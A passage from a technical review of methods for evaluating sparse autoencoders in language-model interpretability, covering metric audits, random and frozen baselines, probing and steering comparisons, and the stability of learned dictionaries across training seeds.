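Chanin accepts a measure if it tracks either indicator, since the two capture different aspects of quality. Sparse probing passes, but it stops being informative before SAEs become good. With k = 16, almost every SAE recognised single directions with over 99% accuracy, even though their direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

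SCR top-500 tends to rank the SAEs in the wrong order, and the size of the intervention may be part of the problem. Five hundred latents make up 12% of a dictionary of 4,096 but less than 1% of one of 65,000, so the figure of −0.64 may not apply to large SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues had already noted that patterns for SCR and TPP break down at 500 latents, and they used top-20 for their main results.

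SCR top-10 does better, but it also fails a simpler check. Chanin built a perfect SAE by giving it the 4,096 most common true directions and their exact activations, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR top-10. Improving a design until it was perfect could therefore lower its score.

He also tried SCR top-10 on three variants of the synthetic data, where its correlation with the direction match ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. He considers this range too wide to be noise, but each variant had only five trained SAEs, and the correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5. The range is therefore weaker evidence than the result for the perfect SAE.

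TPP top-10 is unrelated to the direction match and negatively related to F1. As a control, Chanin repeated the test with directions so rare that the SAEs were not expected to have learned them. TPP was more strongly related to the direction match for these directions (0.42), which suggests that it is affected by something other than how well an SAE separates the concepts it has learned.

Sparse probing can also miss serious damage to an SAE. Chanin took a real SAE and shuffled the directions that its latents add to the reconstruction, without changing when they fire. The SAE could no longer reconstruct anything sensible, but its sparse probing score fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, and its sae-probes and automated interpretation scores stayed at 0.881 and 0.790, because these measures use only the firing of the latents. RAVEL detected the damage, with disentanglement falling from 0.697 to 0.290,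 and so did SCR.

The directions of latents matter to an investigator who edits a model through them, but may not matter to one who only reads latents to monitor the model. RAVEL disentanglement is the only measure in the audit that both detects damage to these directions and varies little with the seed.

### Telling SAEs apart

For the third test, Chanin trained four clearly different SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and scored them at 28 points during training. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, each with an L0 of 50 or 100. As training went on, TPP rose at top-10 but fell at top-50 and above in all four SAEs, so whether training seems to help depends on the choice of N. SCR fell at top-500, and for the two BatchTopK SAEs it fell even at top-10.

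Chanin takes the decline as a sign that the measures are faulty, but this assumes that more training makes an SAE better, which is not certain. These SAEs have an L0 well below the 200 or so that he and Garriga-Alonso estimated for this language model in *Sparse but Wrong*, so some of the decline could be real damage from mixed directions. The synthetic data provide separate evidence that SCR top-500 is faulty. The case against TPP top-500 is less clear, because its scores followed the direction match reasonably well on those data.

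To test whether a measure can separate the four SAEs, Chanin divided the spread between their average scores by the typical fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. This ratio was about 14 for mean squared error and between 5 and 7 for sae-probes, but only 1.8 for automated interpretation and 1.0 for the RAVEL cause score. At a ratio of 1, the SAEs differ from each other no more than a single SAE fluctuates between checkpoints, so comparing them at one checkpoint is close to guessing at random.

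Most researchers compare SAEs that are much more alike. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of smaller dictionaries sampled at each training step. He trained each variant with three seeds and split the variation in every score into the parts due to the variant, the training seed and the checkpoint. For one-latent sparse probing, the variant accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%.

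He counted a measure as reliable if the variant's share exceeded 20%, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand cases. Only seven of 34 scores passed: mean squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity, the share of latents that are not dead, sae-probes with k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL disentanglement. These seven overlap, because mean squared error, explained variance and cosine similarity all measure reconstruction.

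The measures also disagreed. The average correlation between the rankings from two measures was 0.44 across the four clearly different SAEs, but only 0.08 across the similar variants. With agreement that low, a researcher could make almost any variant look best by choosing the measure after seeing the results. The measures may be too crude to separate the variants, or the variants may be about equally good. In either case, a small lead on one measure is no reason to adopt a new setting.

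### Using SAEBench after the audit

Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP, and to treat the separate RAVEL cause and isolation scores with the same caution. He recommends reporting reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing, RAVEL disentanglement and automated interpretation. He considers sae-probes the most reliable of the measures he tested, and attributes this to its many data sets and better-tuned classifiers, two features that other tests could adopt.

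Even without SCR and TPP, Matryoshka SAEs do well on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, and they had the best direction match on the synthetic data. There is therefore still a case for the design, though with less support than SAEBench first seemed to give it. Karvonen and colleagues put the Matryoshka lead on SCR at 30 to 40%, which noise alone does not explain, but it is unclear whether a higher SCR score means a better SAE.

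The audit's noise test covers three families of language model, but its training test uses only Gemma 2 2B. The clearly different SAEs had one training seed each. The similar variants had three, which is the minimum for separating the sources of variation. The synthetic data could not test automated interpretation or RAVEL, so these measures have passed fewer checks than sparse probing. This matters most for automated interpretation, because safety investigators rely on the names of latents.

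Chanin also co-wrote SynthSAEBench, so his verdict on validity depends on data he helped design and on its assumption that concepts are directions. But he also co-wrote SAEBench and had little to gain from finding fault with it. His code and SAEs are public, and on one SAE his average scores closely matched the published SAEBench results.

No published reply to the audit is known as of October 2026. The latest known description of the SAEBench software, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, accompanies version 0.6.0, which predates the audit. It includes sae-probes and lists SCR and TPP without a warning. An earlier edition did not include sae-probes and described RAVEL as under development. Papers that report SAEBench results may therefore have used different tests, so readers need to know which version and settings each used. The developers keep a separate copy of the code with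 fixed software versions for reproducing the original results, including the SCR and TPP scores.

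## Comparing against random and simple baselines

A sparse probing accuracy of 0.72 could come mostly from what an SAE has learned, or mostly from having 70,000 latents to choose from. An evaluator can find out which by comparing the score with a baseline. A null baseline is a version of a method with its learning removed or restricted, and it shows what score is possible without that learning. One example is the judge that scores 0.71 on automated interpretation by always answering "no". A simple baseline is a method that does the same job with less compute or effort, and it shows whether the complicated method's results justify the extra.

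A method can beat a random baseline and still lose to a simple one. For example, an SAE may detect French text far better than a random dictionary does but worse than a linear classifier trained on a few hundred labelled texts. The SAE would then have learned something about French, but it wouldn't be the best tool for detecting it.

### Recovering 3,200 known directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on generated activations. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension, compared with about 21 in SynthSAEBench. Each activation was a sum of about 20 active directions with random strengths, and the directions fired independently. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

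In one version of the task, every direction fires equally often. BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs (JumpReLU switches a latent on only above a learned threshold) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the task can be solved.

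In the other version, the most common direction fires in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. The most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all firings, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing most of the dictionary. The version with equal frequencies is stronger evidence against explained variance as a measure of recovery, because no small group of directions accounts for most of the firings.

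Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, whose directions are correlated. TopK again came first, with an average similarity of 0.825 between true and learned directions at an L0 of 100, and Matryoshka came last with 0.375. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, however, had found Matryoshka SAEs best at matching the true directions. They matched latents to directions one to one, whereas Korznikov and colleagues took the closest match. Differences in training may also have contributed to the disagreement. Until someone applies both measures to the same SAEs, the ranking remains uncertain.

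### Freezing parts of a real SAE

The second experiment used activations from real language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B. Alongside each ordinary SAE, Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions on the same 500 million tokens:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions of the latents keep their random starting values. Training can change only when and how strongly each latent fires, apart from a fixed offset.
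- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random. Training sets the firing thresholds and the directions.

Their main result is that the baselines nearly match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts with RAVEL. They conclude that these metrics are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

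However, the scores come from different baselines. The 0.69 belongs to the frozen decoder and the 0.73 to the soft-frozen one. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on Gemma 2 2B:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
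| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline does well on every measure. The frozen decoder is far behind on reconstruction, and the gap is similar with JumpReLU (0.58 against 0.85). The soft-frozen decoder does well on reconstruction and editing but scores more than 0.12 lower on probing with five latents.

### What the restricted versions still learn

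The soft-frozen decoder, which comes closest to the trained SAE, has considerable freedom to learn. If r is a latent's starting direction and its similarity to r falls to 0.8, the new direction is

w = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is a direction at right angles to r that training can choose. The factor is 0.6 because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. If u is the direction of a concept, the latent has a similarity of 0.6 with that concept. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the closest of 73,728 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.09.

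Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary concept having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They take this as evidence that the soft-frozen SAE cannot have learned meaningful directions. The calculation rules out a close match, but a latent with a similarity of 0.6 to a concept could still carry a lot of information about it.

Their own results show that a small learned change to the directions accounts for much of the performance. With starting directions drawn uniformly at random, the fully frozen decoder explained 43% of the variance. When the directions could move to a similarity of 0.95 with their starting positions, which allows a learned part of at most 0.31, explained variance rose to 69% and the editing score rose from 0.56 to 0.68.

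Ordinary SAEs may work in a similar way for much of their training. After 5% of training, most directions in one JumpReLU SAE were still close to their starting values, but explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs get most of their reconstruction quality from small adjustments to random directions, though they do not claim to have confirmed this.

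Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder. Chanin's audit showed, by shuffling the latents' directions, that sparse probing and automated interpretation depend only on how the latents fire, so freezing the decoder removes little of what these two measures test. The frozen encoder is a better null baseline for them. Its probing accuracy of 0.638 is 0.138 above guessing, while the trained SAE is 0.221 above guessing, so about 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing requires no learned firing patterns beyond the thresholds. With so many latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

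Automated interpretation separates the frozen encoder from the trained SAE much more clearly. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

The editing scores should also be compared with the score for an edit that changes nothing, which would average 0.5 (a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1). The frozen decoder's 0.554 is only about a quarter of the way from 0.5 to the trained SAE's 0.720. The trained SAEs score about 0.51 in a later layer of Gemma and about 0.53 in Llama 3 8B. The baselines come close to them there mainly because the trained SAEs barely do better than no edit.

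Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons. They did significantly better in 21 of the 30 comparisons on probing and in 20 on editing. With three seeds per version, the tests could easily have missed real differences in the remaining cases.

The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the main scores suggest. Trained SAEs do learn something that the frozen versions lack, but a probing score without a baseline greatly overstates how much. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods and do not reject SAEs. They recommend the following minimal protocol for anyone who uses standard metrics to claim that a new design learns meaningful features:

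1. Train all three baselines with the same data and hyperparameters as the new design. Draw the frozen decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, and the starting directions of the other two uniformly at random.
2. Score the new design and the baselines on every metric used to support the claim.
3. Use several seeds where feasible, to check that the gaps are stable.
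4. Judge the gap on each metric separately, without reducing the results to a single pass or fail.

Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one high-end graphics processor, so the protocol raises training time per seed from about 12 hours to about 48. An evaluator who can run only one baseline should pick the one that removes what the metric measures. This is the frozen encoder for probing and interpretation, and the frozen decoder for reconstruction and editing.

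### SAEs on untrained language models

An evaluator can also train the SAE as usual but randomize the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first was the model before training. In the second, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The third was similar but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token (a word or part of a word) when it enters the model.

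They also built a control that should fail. It keeps the trained weights but gives every token a new random vector each time it occurs, so the activations contain no consistent information about the text.

A language model wrote a description of each of 100 latents per SAE, then used it to judge whether the latent fires on marked words in new texts. In the largest model, the AUROC of these judgments was about the same for the trained and random versions, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar. In the smallest model, the trained version had a clearer advantage.

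A random network can give interpretable latents because text already has structure when it enters. Suppose an embedding x is a sum of a few active components, x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same components are active but have new directions, and an SAE can still search for them. This argument applies only to the linear parts of a network. Heap and colleagues also experimented with small random networks that had nonlinear parts, and found signs that these networks preserve or even increase the sparse structure. They do not determine which effect explains the results in language models.

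A latent that fires only on the word "serendipitous" is easy to describe, and the description will be correct even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on one token. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not show the same rise. The measure is crude, because a latent that fires on unrelated words also has high entropy, but it shows a difference between trained and random models that the interpretation scores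 do not.

Korznikov and colleagues cite the paper under its earlier title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, as evidence that SAEs find spurious features. In the current version, Heap and colleagues make the more limited claim that high average interpretation scores do not prove that an SAE has found learned computations. They explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

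Heap and colleagues also discuss two earlier results that contrast with their own. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that interpretation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, which fits the larger gap between trained and random models among small Pythia models. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is different because a useful concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or visible in the input the way an unusual word is.

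### Probing with ordinary classifiers

If an evaluator has labelled examples of a concept, the obvious baseline for an SAE is a classifier trained directly on the model's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared the two, mainly on Gemma 2 9B, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations.

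They tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already has the baselines. For each task, they chose the method with the highest validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC, once with only the baselines available and once with SAE probes added. This avoids oracle selection, where the method is chosen by its test score, but adding a method can lower the test AUROC if that method does well on the validation data by luck.

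With plenty of balanced data, the selection rule chose an SAE probe for 14 of 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, where separate latents for concepts might compensate for poor data. They tested probes with as few as two training examples, with very uneven classes, and with up to half the labels flipped, and found no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

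SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences, but this fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. The latent fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one. An investigator who trusted the label "mentions of living rooms" would have missed this limit.

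The choice of baseline can change the result of such a comparison. In their main tests, Kantamneni and colleagues used only the activations at the last token of each text. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used every token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the baselines a method that also uses every token and learns how much weight to give each one. The SAE share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on a weak baseline.

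### Steering with prompts and simple vectors

Researchers also steer a model by setting a latent to a high value so that the model writes about the corresponding concept. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other ways of detecting and steering concepts in two Gemma 2 models. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers. For each concept, they had a language model write 72 texts containing it and used another 72 texts without it as negative examples.

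One of their simplest competitors, difference-in-means, needs no training beyond two averages:

w = (average activation on texts with the concept) − (average activation on texts without it)

The evaluator detects the concept by measuring how far a new activation points along w, and steers the model by adding a multiple of w to its activations. Wu and colleagues found that methods of this kind worked best for detection, while asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive on either task.

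A judge model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 separately for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0, so a method can't score well by forcing a concept into unreadable text.

The concepts came from automatic descriptions of the SAE's own latents. If a description is wrong, the SAE loses points even though its latent may steer the model well towards something else, so this choice can hurt SAEs although it seems to favour them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore named latents after the topic tags that Stack Exchange users give their questions, such as "baseball". They took posts from 11 of the site's forums and looked for latents that fire on posts with one tag and rarely on others. They also filtered the latents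 by a measure of how well each can steer the model, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

Steering with these latents came close to the AxBench score of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, but was still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair competitor because developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection matters much more to a researcher who wants to know whether a latent represents a concept than to a developer who just wants the model to behave differently.

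Their result shows that poor names and settings explain part of the SAEs' weak performance in AxBench. It does not show that SAEs would match LoRA on AxBench's original concepts, because the experiment used the most promising latents and a steering strength tuned separately for each one. Their method also uses thousands of labelled posts, so it loses the main advantage of an unsupervised method.

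In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and lowered the priority of further SAE research. Korznikov and colleagues cite this report and AxBench as evidence that other approaches often outperform SAEs. The DeepMind report and the probing study are not fully independent, because they share two authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda.

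### Finding what nobody has labelled

The main reply to these comparisons is that SAEs are for discovery. Researchers can build a classifier or a steering vector only for a concept they have already thought of, while an SAE produces thousands of candidates without their specifying any. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this advantage in principle. A classifier finds one broad direction for its task, whereas an SAE can split the task into several features.

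A lack of labels is not enough to give SAEs an advantage, because anyone who can describe a concept in words can now get training data for a classifier almost for free. Wu and colleagues report that each of their generated examples cost less than $0.00006, so 144 of them cost less than a cent. SAEs therefore have an advantage only for concepts that nobody has thought to describe, which may include the most important ones in a safety investigation.

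Kantamneni and colleagues give two examples of such discoveries. In a data set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one latent separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82 but fired mostly on punctuation. This led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. In a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another latent often did not match the labels, and many of the mismatched labels were wrong.

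In both cases, they later reached the same conclusion with logistic regression. For the ChatGPT texts, they ran the classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most to punctuation. They had still found the problem first with the SAE, and on the mislabelled sentences a single SAE latent was more accurate than the classifier. However, a problem is easier to find with the second tool, because researchers already know what they are looking for. A fairer test would hide several flaws in a data set and give two groups of investigators the same amount of time to find them, one using an SAE and the other using simple classifiers.

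### Simple detectors for time series

Time-series researchers have had a similar argument about deep anomaly detectors. *Position: Quo Vadis* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared published deep detectors with methods that take only a few lines of code. One scores each measurement by its distance from the nearest measurement in the normal training data. Another uses PCA to reconstruct each new measurement from the main directions of variation in the normal data, and scores it by the reconstruction error.

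For example, suppose two sensors in a pump always show equal values between 0 and 4, with an average of 2, when the pump is working normally. The main direction is the line where the two values are equal. If a fault produces the reading (3, 1), the closest point on that line is (2, 2), and each sensor has an error of 1. A check of each sensor's normal range would miss the fault, because 3 and 1 are both within that range.

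The table shows F1 scores without point adjustment. SWaT and WADI contain sensor readings from water systems, and SMD contains data from computer servers. GDN is a neural network that models the relations between sensors, and TranAD and Anomaly Transformer use transformers, as language models do. The random detector flags each point with probability one half.

| Detector | SWaT | WADI, 127 sensors | WADI, 112 sensors | SMD |
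|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA error | 0.833 | 0.501 | 0.655 | 0.572 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.782 | 0.281 | 0.568 | 0.463 |
| GDN | 0.810 | 0.347 | 0.571 | 0.526 |
| TranAD | 0.799 | 0.340 | 0.511 | 0.457 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.765 | 0.209 | 0.503 | 0.426 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.080 |

PCA has the highest F1 on all four. Some papers leave out 15 of WADI's sensors without explaining why, and this alone raises GDN's F1 from 0.347 to 0.571. With point adjustment, the random detector would have beaten every other detector in the table on SWaT and on both versions of WADI.

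Sarfraz and colleagues then tested whether the deep detectors need their complexity. They trained a linear model to imitate the output of each deep detector and used the linear model to detect anomalies. On SWaT, F1 changed from 0.810 to 0.808 for GDN and from 0.799 to 0.800 for TranAD. On the smaller version of WADI, it fell from 0.571 to 0.543 for GDN but rose from 0.511 to 0.572 for TranAD. On these data, a linear approximation detects anomalies about as well as the deep network, even if the network has learned a complicated function.

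The comparison also has weaknesses. Sarfraz and colleagues followed the protocol of the earlier papers by choosing every threshold with the test labels, and they reported the best result among several ways of rescaling the errors. PCA still leads GDN without any rescaling, by 0.802 to 0.767 on SWaT and 0.600 to 0.549 on the smaller WADI, so rescaling does not explain its lead. The choice of metric matters more, since GDN (0.762) and TranAD (0.764) score slightly better than PCA (0.744) by AUPR on SWaT. Sarfraz and colleagues also warn that SWaT is unreliable and that researchers should stop using it as a benchmark.

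The results on these benchmarks give little reason to prefer the deep detectors, but they do not show that deep networks are useless for time series. The sets of anomalies that the detectors found matched one another much more closely than they matched the labels, so the data may consist largely of anomalies that every method finds easily and anomalies that are too hard for any of them. A better model might score higher than the others on a benchmark with more anomalies of intermediate difficulty.

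Deep detectors also fell behind the best older methods on average in *MacrOData*, a later study of tabular data. This supports including a simple detector in every comparison, although it does not confirm the ranking on time series. PCA takes little computation, so there is no practical reason to leave it out of a paper on a new deep detector.

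## Repeating training runs to test stability

An evaluator can score the same trained model again, as Chanin did for SAEBench, to see how noisy the measurement is. Training a new model from another seed tests whether the method finds the same things a second time. A developer who cites a latent or a failure cluster in a safety report needs evidence from retraining, because a finding that disappears with a new seed may depend more on the seed than on the network.

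A stability test should compare what repeated training runs find as well as their scores, because runs with the same score can find different things. Two anomaly detectors can each catch 80 of the same 100 faults but have only 60 of them in common. Two sparse autoencoders can reconstruct activations equally well with different dictionaries, because the training loss depends only on reconstruction accuracy and sparsity, and many dictionaries score about the same on both.

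Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, even training on 5 million vectors gave reconstruction and probing scores close to the reference. But only 2.2% of the latents in the BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million vectors had a close counterpart in the reference SAE, and only 28.9% did with 50 million. In one loosely matched pair from a ReLU SAE, one latent responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

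This experiment varies the amount of data, not the seed. The runs probably share their starting weights, since two of the three published example pairs have the same index number in both SAEs, which would hardly ever happen by chance among thousands of latents. The experiment shows that scores can be similar when dictionaries differ, but measuring the effect of a new seed requires other experiments.

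### What two dictionaries share

For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They compared two SAEs by running the one-to-one matching described earlier on the encoder weights and again on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both.

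Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on Pythia-160M from different random seeds, shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Adding more seeds only slowly increased the share of latents with a match. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap was smaller in SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active latents per input, and it grew with longer training.

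Some of the latents without a counterpart were interpretable. One responded to articles and other common words in legal language, and its description scored 0.91 at predicting when it fired. Its nearest match in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words. A good automated interpretation score therefore does not guarantee that a latent will reappear in another training run.

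The share of latents that two SAEs have in common also depends on the similarity cut-off. Suppose two small SAEs have five matched pairs of latents, with similarities of 0.95, 0.88, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.30. At a cut-off of 0.6, 80% of the latents count as shared. The share falls to 60% at 0.7, 40% at 0.8 and 20% at 0.9. If all five similarities were 0.69, the average would fall only from 0.71 to 0.69, but no latents would count as shared at 0.7.

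Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never reach a similarity of 0.7, even though this corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, rotated a whole dictionary at random and found no pair above 0.7. They also found that matched latents from different seeds tend to fire on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. These checks support 0.7 as a sign of real correspondence on the small model they used, Pythia-70M, but don't show that it is a natural boundary.

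### Three views of unstable latents

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful decomposition of a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) accept that instability is a problem but argue that better designs can reduce it. They want researchers to report consistency routinely, and propose measuring it with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which needs no cut-off. PW-MCC is calculated like the mean correlation coefficient used earlier on generated activations, but it averages the similarities between two trained dictionaries instead of between a trained dictionary and the true one.

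Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached an average similarity of 0.80. This is compatible with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on the same model, because their figure is the share of latents above a similarity cut-off, and the SAEs differed in size and layer. Song and colleagues also found that latents that fire more often are more consistent, with an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most common.

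Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. Many latents in their ReLU SAEs rarely fired, which lowered the average. Song and colleagues also chose each design's settings by its PW-MCC, so their figures show what each design can achieve after tuning for consistency.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability with many more runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated, for each latent in one SAE, the share of the other 95 that contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if this share is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. The table compares several designs, all with 16,384 latents:

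| Design | Active latents per input | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |

These results match Paulo and Belrose's finding that ReLU SAEs are more stable, but the ReLU SAE also has the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU matches the best reconstruction in the table with about a third as many unstable latents as TopK. More than half the latents in the main TopK setting recur in nearly every run, so the dictionary does not depend entirely on the seed.

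Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much the unstable latents matter by switching off random groups of latents. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, versus 0.44%). Removing the unstable latents barely changed explained variance or the model's next-word predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. Descriptions of unstable latents also tended to concern spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, but in only 11% of the descriptions of stable latents.

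The test measures average effects on ordinary text. A latent that fires only when a model is about to deceive someone would barely affect these averages, even if it were the most important one in the dictionary. Rare latents are also the least consistent across training runs, so safety investigators cannot assume that unstable latents are unimportant.

### Different directions in the same subspace

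Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that some of the instability may arise because several latents together cover the same small subspace in every run, but each run divides that subspace differently. Suppose three latents in one SAE have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and three in another have (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, −2/3, 2/3). No similarity between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so no latent counts as shared at a cut-off of 0.7, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

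They reproduced this in generated data with 80 directions spread over 32 dimensions and another 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane are enough to build every vector in it, so training does little to favor the 20 true directions.

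In GPT-2, the main directions of the unstable latents in one SAE also described the unstable latents in other SAEs well. This result should be compared with chance, because the unstable latents have an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any set of directions. The generated data show that shared subspaces can cause instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that they cause all of it.

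Stability also helps separate trained language models from random ones, which automated interpretation often failed to do in the earlier baseline tests. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had high interpretation scores.

However, stability is an unreliable measure of whether a dictionary is correct. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 true directions and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The SAEs matched the true directions well (0.95), but their PW-MCC was only 0.77 because different runs used the spare latents differently. In the table above, stability increases as the number of active latents (L0) falls from 80 to 32. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded from other language models that L0 values this low make latents mix several concepts. A developer who chose L0 by stability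 alone might therefore get the same mixtures in every run.

### Disentangled representations

A disentangled representation stores each independent factor behind an image, such as an object's colour or position, in a separate coordinate. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) tested six methods said to learn such representations without labels. They trained 12,600 models, one for every combination of method, six regularisation strengths, 50 random seeds and seven data sets.

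Locatello and colleagues found that the choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A run with a poor setting could therefore outscore one with a good setting because of its seed, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

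They also proved that the task is impossible in general. For example, let z₁ and z₂ be independent factors with standard normal distributions, and define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Then u and v are also independent and standard normal. A model that stores u and v can generate the same images with the same probabilities as one that stores z₁ and z₂, but u and v each mix both factors. Locatello and colleagues prove that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any set of independent factors, so no one can tell from the images alone which coordinates are right.

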